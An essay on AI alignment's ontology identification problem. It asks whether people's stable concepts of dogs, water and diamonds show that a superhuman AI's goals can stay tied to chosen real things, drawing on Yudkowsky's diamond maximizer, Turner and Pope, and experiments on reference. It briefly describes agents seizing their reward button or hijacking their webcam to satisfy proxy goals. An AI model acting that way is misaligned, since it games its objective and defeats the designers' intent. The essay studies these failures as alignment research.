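# Does the human grasp of concepts show that a superhuman AI's concepts can be tied to the same things?

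## What is the human case supposed to prove?

AI alignment is the study of how to make an artificial intelligence pursue the goals its designers intend. Part of the difficulty concerns concepts. If designers want a machine to look after dogs or manufacture diamonds, something inside the machine has to represent dogs or diamonds, and the machine's goal has to be tied to that representation. As the machine learns, it may come to understand dogs and diamonds in ways none of its designers foresaw, and they want its goal to still be about the same animals and stones.

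People seem to form concepts of external things, and motives about those things, without much trouble. A child who learns what dogs are and grows fond of them usually stays fond of them, even if she later takes a degree in biochemistry. Some alignment researchers see this human case as an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by giving an instance of it, even if no one can say how to make another. Others doubt that the human case has much bearing on a machine that understands far more than any person does.

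A world model is whatever a mind uses internally to predict what will happen. Its ontology is the kinds of things it represents as existing, such as atoms, quantum fields or people. An ontological shift is a change in this ontology, such as when someone learns that atoms have parts. Ontology identification is the problem of finding something we care about in a world model whose ontology we did not choose, and of continuing to find it as the model changes.

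Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits Peter de Blanc with first defining this problem, in 2011. De Blanc considered an agent with a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes so that the agent can prefer the higher-scoring ones. The programmers write the rule in terms of the objects in the agent's initial ontology. If the agent replaces that ontology with a better one, it can't score anything until it finds a way to translate the rule. Pärnpuu's example is a program for analysing gene sequences, whose programmers state the goal in terms of base pairs. As it processes new discoveries, the program may learn that genes have more fundamental parts which the programmers have never heard of, but the programmers still want the same analysis.

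### The diamond maximizer

The usual illustration comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*. The task is to write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Yudkowsky picked diamond because, unlike happiness, it looks easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. He also gives the program unlimited computing power and no rivals, which removes several other problems.

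Two things can still go wrong. The designers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, since a carbon atom's nucleus has six protons, protons consist of quarks, and quarks may consist of something more fundamental. Or they may know what diamonds are but not where to find them in the agent's model.

Yudkowsky uses AIXI to illustrate the second trouble. AIXI is an idealised agent whose computing power is vast compared with the size of its environment. It considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sense data and rewards, and each hypothesis is a program that predicts what comes next. To make AIXI maximize diamond instead of reward, a designer would have to open up the program that predicts best and read off a quantity of diamond, and there is no general way to do that. The designer understands the program's output, because it has to match the bits from AIXI's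 webcam, but the inside could have any format. Even if it contained an atom-by-atom model of the world, the designer wouldn't know how to read it. Making pictures of diamonds the goal wouldn't help either, because the agent could get those by building a device that takes over its webcam and shows it pictures.

So Yudkowsky tries fixing the format in advance. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, roughly the physics of 1900. They build an agent, AIXI-atomic, whose every hypothesis is a universe of classical, indivisible atoms. In the agent's representation a carbon atom is an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds with. A bit of diamond is then a type-6 object whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects, and a program can count those in any future the agent imagines. The agent starts with a probability for each atomic universe, revises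 the probabilities as sense data come in, and scores each available action *a* like this:

value(*a*) = sum over universes *u* of P(*u*, given the data) × D(*u*, *a*)

D(*u*, *a*) is the number of properly bonded carbon atoms that universe *u* would contain if the agent took action *a*. The agent takes the action with the highest value. This agent might well be a diamond maximizer in a world of indivisible atoms.

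The real world contains nuclei, but when the agent sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses describes a universe where they do. It settles on the simplest atomic universe that would produce the same data. In that universe, an enormous computer built of classical atoms simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to maximize diamond in the outer universe that it believes contains the computer. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know what such an agent would do, but the diamonds in our world would play no part in its reasons.

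He gives an equivalent description that is easier to keep in mind. Picture an agent that does believe in quarks, but whose utility function returns the same number, *c*, for every universe made of them. Let *p* be the probability it still gives to universes with fundamental carbon atoms. Then:

value(*a*) = *p* × (expected diamond in the fundamental-carbon universes, given *a*) + (1 − *p*) × *c*

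No action changes which sort of universe the agent lives in, so the second term is the same for every action and doesn't affect the comparison. Even if *p* is one in a billion, the agent chooses its actions only by what they do in the very improbable worlds where carbon has no parts, and it ignores the world it almost certainly lives in.

A sensible agent that learned about nuclei would have decided that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and would have carried on making diamonds. Yudkowsky calls this step utility rebinding, which means re-attaching a motive to the right thing after an ontological shift. He writes on Arbital that nobody has even a candidate formula for it.

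Rebinding also requires new decisions, because a new ontology brings cases that the old goal never covered. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, and a goal written for indivisible atoms doesn't specify whether it counts as carbon. Yudkowsky compares this with the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. People long valued whole human minds, then found out that minds have parts, and chimpanzees have some of those parts. A rule that redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and cognitive abilities implies an answer about chimpanzees, whether or not its author intended one. Asking the programmers to settle such cases may not help, because the agent also needs a definition of "programmer", and it could lose track of the programmers just as it lost track of the carbon.

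New physics is only the most vivid way for this to happen. A realistic agent would think about wings when designing aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, rather than model everything atom by atom. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it found anything underneath quarks, and Yudkowsky expects the problem to arise at that earlier point.

One commenter on the page thought the whole difficulty came from the choice of example. The commenter argued that diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition by hand, inside a fixed model of the world, which everyone already agrees is hopeless for any goal that matters. A system that learned from experience what a programmer is could presumably use the same learning to work out what a programmer is under a new physical theory. The commenter said the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed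 to have reached the same response independently, but granted that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world.

I think the fair reading of this exchange is that it splits the problem in two.

A learned concept may well keep referring to the same thing after a change in physical theory, but that solves only half the problem. Somebody still has to attach the AI's motive to that concept rather than to a similar one. And the evidence that learned concepts keep their reference in this way comes mostly from people.

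### The argument from people

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In point 19, he writes that there is no known way to use loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces), sensory inputs or rewards to get something inside a system "to point at particular things within the environment". This is narrower than the claim that nobody knows how to make a mind care about the outside world. He allows that a system's goal might come to point at something in the environment "by accident", and gives the example that "Humans ended up pointing to their environments at least partially", though he adds that people also have plenty of inward-looking motives.

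Yudkowsky is worried about what designers can justifiably expect from current methods. He thinks the theory behind these methods covers, at best, goals that are direct functions of sense data or reward, and that a powerful enough system could satisfy such a goal by seizing the reward button. Nobody knows what a webcam would have to show to guarantee that the world is safe. He also says in *AGI Ruin* that he isn't calling any of the difficulties on his list impossible in principle. So a person who loves her dog does not refute point 19, because he had already taken such cases into account.

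Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two alignment researchers, put much more weight on her example in 2022. They objected to Yudkowsky's starting point. He had gone from "build a mind that cares about diamonds" straight to AIXI, and then to proposals such as restricting the agent's hypotheses to a language in which designers can find a diamond category, or defining diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. Turner and Pope asked what evidence singled out those ideas. They argued that minds that care about diamonds already exist, and that a genome and an environment produced each one, so there must be a true, step-by-step causal explanation of how each came to care. There is no guarantee that such an explanation exists for AIXI. They also expected the first human-level AI to form its values in a way more like a person learning within a lifetime than like anything AIXI does, which would make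 the human explanation useful as well as true.

Turner also objects to the theory behind point 19. In his view, a trained system doesn't necessarily want reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those computations may concern things in the world. He points out that researchers have no reliable way to make a trained network care about its sense data, either. That is a reasonable correction to the idea that a machine naturally wants its reward button pressed, but it doesn't supply the missing method, since no one is sure how to make a system care about either dogs or webcam images.

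Turner later added a note to narrow the pair's claim. He meant that the jump to ontology identification for AIXI, as written, lacked evidence, not that there was no valid reason to study it. For separate reasons, he had come to find the ontology identification framing unattractive in some ways, but he said the post was not an argument against it in general. The main point was that people contain mechanisms, guaranteed to exist, that produce values about things like diamonds, which makes people a rich source of evidence. In the original text, Turner also said he did not want to argue that because alignment "works well" for dogs and people, it might work for slightly superhuman systems. He wanted to understand the mechanism, much as one might study birds before building aircraft.

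Neither of them sets the reasoning out in steps, then, and the conclusion that matters most for superhuman AI goes beyond anything they assert. To reach it, someone would have to argue like this:

1. People have concepts of external things, such as diamonds and dogs, and some people care about the things themselves.
2. They mostly go on caring through ontological shifts, for example when they learn what diamonds consist of.
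3. Human minds are physical, so some causal mechanism produces the caring and sustains it.
4. Therefore a physical mind can have motives that attach to external things and stay attached as its ontology changes.
5. Researchers can discover that mechanism and build a system that works the same way, with an object of their own choosing.
6. The mechanism keeps working in a system that understands far more than any person does.
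7. Therefore researchers can build a superhuman AI whose goals stay tied to the real things they chose.

The existence proof ends at line 4. Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of it, though he might quibble about how partial the caring is. Turner and Pope treat finding the mechanism as a research programme, and they say the human example would deserve study even if no one knew that it scaled to greater intelligence. The fact that people love dogs does not by itself support the claims that the mechanism can be copied or that it scales.

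### Reference, binding and intended binding

Much of the argument's appeal comes from conflating three achievements. Reference is the relation between a concept and the things in the world it is about. Binding attaches a motive to a concept, so that the mind acts for the sake of what the concept refers to. A binding is intended if someone other than the mind itself chose its object in advance.

People's words plainly refer to things in the world. A jeweller in 1850 knew nothing about protons, but her word "diamond" referred to the same kind of stone as a physicist's does today. She could hold false beliefs about diamonds, and they would be false because they were about diamonds. In a sense, AIXI-atomic fails even to refer, since nothing in our world corresponds to its type-6 objects.

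Binding is harder to be sure of. In a familiar test, you choose between two buttons. One makes your dog miserable but leaves you believing it is happy, and the other makes the dog happy but leaves you believing it is miserable. Most owners would say they'd press the second. A reader of Turner and Pope's argument objected that the owner is acting on her present estimate of the dog's future happiness, so her motive might attach to the estimate and not to the dog. But every mind has to act on estimates. The buttons separate the dog's welfare from the owner's later belief about it, and an owner who picks the dog's welfare is doing what binding requires. The test's weakness is that it relies on what owners say they would do, since hardly anyone has had to make such a choice.

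Diamonds make a worse example than dogs. Another reader doubted that anyone values diamonds for their chemical composition, and attributed the demand to deceptive marketing and monopoly. A buyer who rejects a laboratory-grown stone with the same carbon lattice evidently wants something besides the lattice, perhaps rarity or what the ring signals about the marriage. Her motive may be stable and still be directed at something other than diamond as Yudkowsky defined it. Turner came to regard the precise physical definition as a red herring.

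Even when a human goal seems to survive a shift in world view, it may not have been rebound. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who helps the poor because the Bible tells her to, loses her faith, and goes on helping them out of common decency. This looks like successful rebinding, but Pärnpuu also observes that people usually have several motives for the same conduct. Someone who disapproves of stealing because he was once robbed, dislikes dishonesty and fears the police would probably go on disapproving if one of those reasons disappeared. So when a person's behaviour stays the same through a change in world view, an observer can't tell from the behaviour alone whether one motive was rebound to its object or the other motives were enough to sustain it.

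The failure is sometimes visible. Yudkowsky suggests that the dismay people feel on hearing that reality is only atoms and void is a small ontology identification problem. Human desires evolved to respond to mental representations, such as the one people have of other people. Describing the same person as a heap of atoms doesn't trigger those desires, so the listener concludes that nothing in the universe matters, a little like an agent that has no use for diamonds made of mere protons and neutrons. Most people get over this dismay, which counts in favour of human binding, though it would be good to know how.

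The human case gives the least support for intended binding, in which someone chooses beforehand what a mind will care about. Nobody decided in advance that a particular child should love dogs. Turner has said that the human genome solves the problem of making minds care about reality millions of times a day. In one sense it does, even though it has no access to the concepts a child will later learn, but it contains no plan against which the child's affections could be judged. Turner and Pope imagine an alien who reports that its people have made computers out of protein, some of which hold human values. Turner concedes in a footnote that the story implies the aliens aligned the computers on purpose, whereas evolution had no such purpose. He considers this difference a side issue, because the thing to be explained is that such minds exist at all. But it is hardly a side issue for someone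 who hopes to choose what an AI will care about, and Turner himself wants to be able to build an AI that produces diamonds and then, by adjusting the process, one that presses green buttons forever.

In the discussion that followed *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's side drew much the same distinction, arguing that minds can care about reality but that nobody knows how to steer their values, as they form, towards a chosen part of it. One participant thought the human example should make the problem look at least slightly more tractable, and suggested looking for cases where people consistently care about something external that has no simple sensory signature. Sex would be poor evidence, because the body rewards it directly. Looking for such cases seems the right kind of test, but even a strong result would show only that human development reliably leads people to care about certain things, not that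 an outsider could choose new ones.

The closest thing to intended binding in ordinary life is one person shaping what another cares about, as parents, teachers and advertisers do. Diamonds may be the best example. If the story about their marketing is right, sellers chose an object and got millions of strangers to want it. But the sellers had the same kind of mind as their customers and shared a language with them, and they only needed people to buy diamonds, whatever those people really wanted.

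There are four objections to applying the human case to a superhuman AI. First, people's world models work at roughly the scale of their concepts, so a dog or a stone stays easy to find in them whatever physicists discover. A superhuman system's world model may not work at that scale. Second, people have innate circuitry, meaning brain structure that the genome specifies, and it may provide much of what a designer would have to build by hand. Third, no parent or teacher has ever had to direct a learner who understood vastly more than they did. Fourth, an existence proof shows that something can be done, which is of limited use to an engineer until someone finds a mechanism that can be copied.

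## How well do human concepts keep their hold when knowledge changes?

The argument from human concepts depends on the psychological claim that people mostly go on caring about the same things after learning what those things consist of. Where researchers have looked closely at how people use their concepts, they have found this claim only partly true.

### The causal theory of reference

The philosophy of language offers one reason to expect people to succeed. On the older description theory, a word refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it, so "water" refers to whatever is clear and drinkable and fills rivers. If nothing fits the description, the word refers to nothing, which is roughly what went wrong with AIXI-atomic's concept of indivisible carbon.

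In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam persuaded many philosophers to adopt a causal theory instead. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) outlines the usual version. Somebody fixes the reference of a term in an initial dubbing, and speakers probably fix it again in later "groundings", when they apply the term to further samples. Other people, who may never have encountered a sample, learn to use the term from them in conversation. Nobody involved needs to know what the stuff is. Martí, in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, states the central idea, which philosophers call externalism, that facts beyond a competent speaker's grasp can help determine what her words refer to.

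The best-known argument for it is in Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. XYZ looks and tastes the same as H2O, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750, no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and a speaker on Earth and her double on Twin Earth would have associated the same description with the word. Most philosophers have judged that her word nevertheless referred to H2O, and her double's to XYZ. If that is right, the difference in reference can't come from what they believed. Putnam concluded that "meanings just ain't in the head", a line repeated in Chemistry World's *Obvious answers with complex interpretations*.

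If samples alone fixed our concepts, rebinding would be easy. A mind would meet some samples, form the concept of whatever those samples are, and attach a motive to it. When it later learned about protons, its beliefs about the stuff would change, but its concept would still refer to the same stuff. The goal would need no translation because it was never defined in terms of the old ontology. On this view, the designers of AIXI-atomic should have shown the machine some diamonds instead of writing down a description of diamond.

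But pointing at a sample doesn't by itself determine what a word refers to. The stone in a ring is a diamond, a crystal, a gem and a lump of carbon, and whoever names it has to mean it as one of these. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". Even "the same substance as this" needs a rule for what counts as the same. Haukioja finds that the argument from the causal theory of reference to the conclusion that all water must be H2O depends on an extra premise, which neither the theory nor chemistry supplies: two samples are the same substance if they have the same chemical structure.

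Philosophers disagree about how serious a problem this is. *Water is not H2O* observes that externalists have often assumed that ordinary kinds line up with scientific ones, and that chemistry can tell us what "water" refers to only if this assumption holds. *Externalism without Essentialism* makes a similar point against Putnam, who later distanced himself from Kripke's view that kinds have essences. It argues that without essences, Putnam no longer had a general notion of "same substance" to guarantee that scientific terms keep their reference when theories change. Raatikainen (2021), in *Natural kind terms again*, defends the causal theory against such critics and thinks they overstate its problems.

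Rebinding requires someone to supply the rule for what counts as the same thing. If people do supply that rule, and base it on hidden structure, the causal theory describes them well. Psychologists have tried to find out whether people do this.

### Which liquids people call water

Malt (1994), in *Water Is Not H2O*, used four experiments with 159 undergraduates to test the idea that people decide what to call water by whether it is H2O. In the first, students estimated the proportion of H2O in various liquids, some called water and some not. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, highlight the two estimates that fit the idea worst, 91 per cent for tea and 83 per cent for salt water. If people went by the amount of H2O, tea would have a better claim than salt water to be called water.

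Judgments of how similar various waters were to one another suggested that a liquid's use, location and source also affect whether people count it as water. Malt inferred from the students' reactions to sentences such as "X is only partly water" that the word "water" may have a strict sense, which fits the chemical view, and a more general one that covers all sorts of mixtures.

One critic, Abbott, replied that coffee is water in the relevant sense, and that people call it coffee only for the practical reason that it has its own name. If so, the experiment revealed more about naming than about the concept. This is a fair objection to the tea result, but it doesn't explain why use and source affect people's judgments.

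Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, repeated much of Malt's work with Italian speakers and added a group of chemists. The chemists matter here because they have shifted from thinking about everyday stuff to thinking about molecules more thoroughly than almost anyone else.

In the estimation task, which had 22 or 23 people in each group, laypeople estimated that the liquids on a list of waters were 69 per cent H2O on average, and chemists estimated 96 per cent. For liquids that don't count as water, such as juices and tea, the average was 51 per cent among laypeople and 68 per cent among chemists. On a causal theory of reference, people can refer to a substance while being badly wrong about its composition, so the low lay estimates for water aren't a problem for the theory.

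The next result is harder to reconcile with the theory. Twenty-six laypeople rated how typical each kind of water was. Their ratings closely followed other laypeople's judgments of how central the liquid was to human life, with a correlation of 0.87, and were unrelated to the estimates of H2O. The chemists' ratings followed centrality almost as closely, at 0.80. Adding the H2O estimates raised the share of variation explained in the chemists' ratings only from 65 to 67 per cent.

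Then 48 laypeople and 62 chemists judged whether sentences were acceptable. Both groups were equally willing to say that the listed waters were "a type of water", but the chemists were more willing to add that they were "only partly water". Their training seems to have given them a second, chemical concept of water, which they use when a question calls for it, without replacing the first. The study compared different people rather than following students through a chemistry degree, so it can't show the change happening in any one person. Still, if learning chemistry made people rebuild their concept of water around H2O, one would expect to see it in chemists.

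### Twin Earth outside philosophy departments

Putnam's argument depends on the judgment that XYZ isn't water. Corcoran tested this judgment on ordinary people in 2018, using versions about water, gold and tigers. The average answer fell near the middle of the scale because people split into two camps, with few undecided.

Tobia and colleagues suspected that many people wanted to give both answers. They reused Corcoran's stories word for word, so that they couldn't tilt the wording in their own favour, and wrote new versions in which the substance didn't even look like the familiar one. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each person read one story and chose among three statements: the thing is a member of the kind, it is not a member, or there is a sense in which it is and a deeper sense in which it isn't. The percentages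 came out like this:

| Story | Both, in different senses | Is a member | Is not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like water | 54 | 21 | 25 |
| Looks like gold | 68 | 6 | 26 |
| Looks like a tiger | 42 | 21 | 37 |
| Doesn't look like water | 15 | 4 | 81 |
| Doesn't look like gold | 19 | 11 | 69 |
| Doesn't look like a tiger | 25 | 0 | 75 |

In Putnam's Twin Earth story, XYZ is a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical structure. Only a quarter of people who read the story gave the usual philosophers' answer, that XYZ is not water. Only about a fifth called it simply water, so both hidden structure and appearance mattered to people.

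In a follow-up, 182 people rated the two halves of the mixed statement separately, from 1 to 7. When the substance looked familiar, average agreement was 4.73 for "there's a sense in which it is" and 4.39 for "there's a sense in which it isn't", both slightly above the midpoint of 4. Someone who simply found the case borderline might answer this way, just as we might say that a man of five foot eleven is in a sense tall and in a sense not. Tobia and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it to future experiments.

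People's answers also depended on the purpose of the question. In another experiment, 456 people read one of the Twin Earth stories. Some then read that a university had to supply its science students with water for a practical test, and others read that a town banned home pools of water without approval. People were more willing to count the Twin Earth liquid as water under the town's rule than under the university's. The same pattern appeared in a more realistic case, a genetically modified salmon that looked and tasted like any other. Both 150 people online and 193 graduate students, nearly all from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, were more willing to call the fish salmon at a farmers' market than in a laboratory. The graduate students' answers didn't differ overall from the online sample's, so careless reading probably doesn't explain the effect.

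Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016), in *Ambiguous Reference*, had already defended a view that predicts this. They think kind terms take a causal reading in some conversations and a descriptive one in others. *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019) presents three experiments in which appearance and underlying nature were both central to kind membership, but membership came in degrees. The more a new sample resembled the standard ones, the more people counted it as the same kind.

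*Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) reports evidence against the ambiguity view. In an online experiment, 600 people read about newly discovered samples that looked like a familiar kind but had a different deep structure. The experimenters asked about membership using three different sets of questions. They didn't find the pattern that the ambiguity view predicts, and the answers fitted the traditional view that underlying essence is the only test. The results may conflict with those of Tobia and colleagues because that team gave people a ready-made sentence containing both answers, and many agreed with it.

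Answers also vary between groups of people. In a ten-country survey that Mazzuca and colleagues describe, Indonesians and Indians were less likely than Americans to judge a water-like liquid by its chemistry, and people with more education were more likely to do so. Perhaps people learn the philosophers' intuition partly at school. Cohnitz and Haukioja, in *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*, accept that such variation may exist but find it far from clear which kinds would count against externalism. Some philosophers deny that surveys of intuitions bear on reference at all.

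Even if the 2023 experiment is right that hidden structure alone decides what counts as water, that is a result about the word. A thirsty traveller on Twin Earth would be glad of a glass of XYZ, provided it was safe to drink, and wouldn't feel cheated when a chemist told her what it was. Her concept of water may refer to H2O, but she wants something to drink. On Earth a glass of water is both, so nobody has to know which one she wanted.

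### Diamond, from carbon to the laboratory

With diamonds they did come apart, and a great deal of money depended on the answer.

For most of history, people knew diamond by its hardness and brilliance but did not know what it was made of. In the 1770s Antoine Lavoisier found that it burned, and in 1797 the English chemist Smithson Tennant showed that it was carbon, because it gave off as much carbon dioxide as the same weight of charcoal. Jewellers went on selling the same stones to customers who still wanted them. The causal theory fits this well, since it implies that "diamond" had referred to a form of carbon even before anyone knew it.

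But Tennant's discovery put diamond and charcoal in the same chemical category. If buyers had wanted more of the same substance, and the same substance meant the same element, charcoal should have satisfied them, yet nobody drew that conclusion. In 1913, William and Lawrence Bragg used X-rays to work out how the carbon atoms in diamond are arranged, which gave a structural reason to separate the two. Until then, people kept them apart by hardness and sparkle, as they always had. Contrary to the simple version of the causal theory, they used these familiar properties to choose which facts about hidden structure would count.

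The second test came when General Electric made diamonds in a press in 1954. By the 2010s, several companies were growing gem-quality stones in quantity. A laboratory-grown diamond is a sort of Twin Earth case in reverse, with the same lattice as a mined stone but a different history.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which publishes guides for jewellery sellers, used to define a diamond as a natural mineral consisting essentially of crystallised carbon. In 2018 it removed the word "natural" because producers could now make stones with essentially the same properties, though it still expects sellers to tell customers when a stone was grown in a laboratory. In 2025 the Gemological Institute of America, whose reports help set the prices of individual stones, sharpened the distinction between mined and laboratory-grown diamonds. It stopped giving laboratory-grown stones the detailed colour and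 clarity grades it gives mined ones, and began sorting them into "premium" and "standard" because nearly all of them fell within a narrow range. The two bodies changed their classifications in opposite directions, and neither had discovered anything new about the crystal.

By then a laboratory-grown diamond cost a small fraction of what a mined one did, even when a customer couldn't tell them apart by eye. In 2025 the mining company De Beers announced that it would close Lightbox, its laboratory-grown brand, and said that wholesale prices for laboratory-grown diamonds in jewellery had fallen by about 90 per cent.

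If buyers had wanted the crystal itself, they should have welcomed cheaper laboratory-grown diamonds, and many did. Some of these buyers may only have wanted the look, but cubic zirconia had offered roughly that look for decades at a much lower price. Anyone who turned down cubic zirconia and then bought a laboratory-grown diamond presumably cared about the material, or at least about being able to call it diamond. Other buyers went on paying far more for mined stones, perhaps for their billion years underground, their rarity or what the expense conveys to a fiancée. We can't separate these motives by looking at prices, because mined stones have all three attractions.

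Before diamonds could be synthesized, all these buyers behaved alike, and an observer would have said that they shared a desire for diamond. Many of them probably couldn't have said which feature they were paying for, because they had never had to choose. If so, no earlier fact about what they really wanted could settle the choice when it came, and some of them had to decide then.

### Wei Dai's robot

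In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) questions whether people translate their motives into a new ontology at all. "Ontological crisis" is de Blanc's term for the problem of goals written in an outdated ontology.

He imagines a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. Its world model consists of everyday objects that obey something like school physics, and its goals are about those objects. A prankster upgrades the model to modern particle physics. The robot's utility function is written for a list of objects with shapes and colours, so it returns an error when it receives particles, and the robot crashes.

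In his view, people have much the same design. In our everyday world models, the self, other people and "dumb matter" are basic. Someone's pain is something like a label attached to that person, and our motives rely on such labels. A person can easily be selfish because she only has to treat the object marked "self" differently from the rest. An AI whose world model contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

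Yet people keep functioning when they learn physics. As far as Wei Dai can tell, this is because we keep our old ontology and motives and add some rules of thumb that use physics in limited circumstances. An archaeologist can use nuclear decay to date a bone without thinking of her family as nuclei. Dai considers this rather clever, because it spares us from deciding exactly which patterns of particles make up pain or a self.

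If he is right, many apparent cases of successful rebinding involve no rebinding. The woman who loved dogs both before and after her biochemistry degree may never have had to identify a dog in terms of molecules. One commenter objected that learning that apples consist of atoms had never made it hard to eat one, which is true but is also what the theory predicts.

Another commenter made a better objection, that our motives were about the real world all along. The world determines what is in a person's mental map by some definite process, and the person then judges what is in the map according to their motives. Together, these processes form a rule that runs from the physical world to a value judgment. This seems right for ordinary cases, but it helps less with the future Wei Dai has in mind, in which people might have countless copies of themselves or merge into group minds without clear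 boundaries. The process that produces the map has never been applied to such things, and we can't know how it would represent them.

LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear example of an ontological crisis in humans. Wei Dai doubts that it is one, or at least that it is a severe one, because a world of gods, self, other people and matter is very close to the same world without the gods, and neither resembles a world of particles. A commenter pointed out that someone who derived every duty from God's will would lose all of them at once. Wei Dai questioned whether anyone really has such an ethics, whatever they profess. This is close to Pärnpuu's point that people usually have several motives for the same conduct.

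Despair at a world of mere atoms is a better candidate. One commenter described being depressed for about two weeks after he stopped believing that the universe had a meaning. He recovered after deciding that he cared about things simply because his genes and brain were set up to care, and he said he loved life more than before. His recovery is encouraging, but it came from changing his explanation of why he cared. He resumed his old goals in the old ontology instead of restating them in terms of atoms.

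Other concepts hold up less well. One reader mentioned two members of the forum whose compassion for suffering animals had led them to want to exterminate all animals except a few pampered pets. They still cared, but they had extended a motive that began with particular creatures into a more general theory of suffering, and reached a conclusion that most animal lovers would find horrifying.

Wei Dai seriously considered that human values might have no principled translation into a new world model, since evolution assembled our world models haphazardly. A commenter saw the opposite problem. If a translation only has to keep the robot collecting change in the house it was built for, a great many translations will pass, and they will differ on everything else.

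### Discoveries and decisions

The commenter's diagnosis fits the diamond trade and some scientific cases. Heavy water contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron. Most people would now call it a kind of water, but the philosopher Joseph LaPorte has argued that chemists didn't discover this, and didn't discover that water is H2O either. Massimi (2012) disputes his account in *Dwatery ocean*. If LaPorte is right, earlier use of the word "water" left the matter open, and chemists settled it by choosing how to use the word from then on. Carbon-14 posed the same kind of question for the diamond maximizer.

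In Yudkowsky's chimpanzee example, the choice matters morally. He supposes that we already know all the relevant facts about chimpanzees' brains and abilities, so no further experiment could tell us whether to care about them as we care about people. Someone who had only ever met ordinary humans, and valued them, could extend that concern to chimpanzees or withhold it, and her earlier attitude wouldn't show either choice to be a mistake.

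Yudkowsky suggests that it may be possible to separate the problem of carrying a concept over to a new ontology when there are no awkward cases, as if carbon had only one isotope, from the problem of ruling on the awkward cases. People seem good at the first. They recognise the same stones, animals and neighbours after learning physics, though if Wei Dai is right, they often do this by keeping the old ontology. They mostly settle the awkward cases by making a choice, and their choices vary from person to person and, if Tobia and colleagues are right, with the purpose of the question.

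Nobody has counted how often human concepts keep their hold when knowledge changes and how often they lose it. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, notes that discussions of the problem in AI typically use examples where it seems fairly obvious how people would want things resolved, and it describes a scenario that its author wouldn't know how to resolve. Examples like carbon and its protons make fitting an old concept to new knowledge look more like discovery than it probably is.

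A buyer who settles on mined stones, or a reader of primatology who starts to care about chimpanzees, is deciding how to extend her own motive, so none of this need bother her. But a designer who wants an AI to keep pursuing a chosen goal has reason to worry, because the AI could extend that goal as reasonably as a person would and still not extend it the way the designer would have.

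## Do people succeed because their world models work at the scale of their concepts?

If Wei Dai is right that people cope with new physics by keeping their old ontology and adding to it, one reason may be that they have no alternative. A woman who learns quantum mechanics can't use it to work out whether her dog will come when she calls, because a ten-kilogram dog contains roughly a billion billion billion atoms. She still predicts the dog's behavior by thinking about the dog, so she keeps using the concept that her affection attached to.

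The scale objection is that the human case shows a motive can survive learning new physics, but not that it can survive once the mind stops using the concept it depends on. Learning physics has never made anyone stop using the concept of a dog. A learner with far more computing power might predict what a dog will do without any such concept, or with concepts that divide up the animal and its surroundings differently. Its designers would then have no ready-made concept to tie a motive to. If they had tied one at an earlier stage, the system might since have moved on to a model that doesn't use the old concept.

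### The scale at which people think

Psychologists have measured how general everyday concepts are. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Eleanor Rosch and colleagues (1976) gave students category names at three levels of generality, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair, and 90 seconds to write down what the members have in common. The students wrote very little for furniture, a great deal for chair, and hardly any more for kitchen chair. Other experiments pointed to the same middle level. People make similar movements to sit in different chairs, but no movement is common to furniture in general. The outlines of different chairs also overlap enough that people can recognise an average of them. Rosch's group called this middle level the basic level, and it is roughly the level at which one word gives a person the most information for the least effort.

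A creature with different abilities might find categories at some other level most useful. Rosch's group had expected maple and trout to be basic categories, but for their students the basic categories were tree and fish. James Tanaka and Marjorie Taylor (1991) later found that dog and bird experts used specific categories within their own field, such as beagle, about as readily as most people use dog. So knowledge shifts the scale at which people think, but the shift is small, and an expert on beagles still has the concept of a dog.

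The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars described a much larger gap in *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962). His "manifest image" is the world as people ordinarily understand it, made up of persons and visible things. His "scientific image" explains that world using things nobody can see, such as particles and fields. Sellars thought the scientific image was the better account of what exists, but he didn't expect it to replace talk of persons. Calling something a person partly means saying what duties it and others have to each other, and a list of particles doesn't include those duties. He wanted to join the concept of a person to the scientific image rather than translate it into statements about particles.

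Educated people live with both the manifest and the scientific image, much as Wei Dai described, so we have few real tests of what happens when the manifest image is no longer available.

### Would a better predictor need dogs?

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), John Wentworth describes the extreme case of an AI that models the whole world directly in quantum fields. Its model would in a sense contain dogs and people, because it would simulate the fields that make them up. But its reasoning would never use a concept of a dog or a person, so anyone who wanted to give it a human goal would have to specify that goal in terms of quantum fields.

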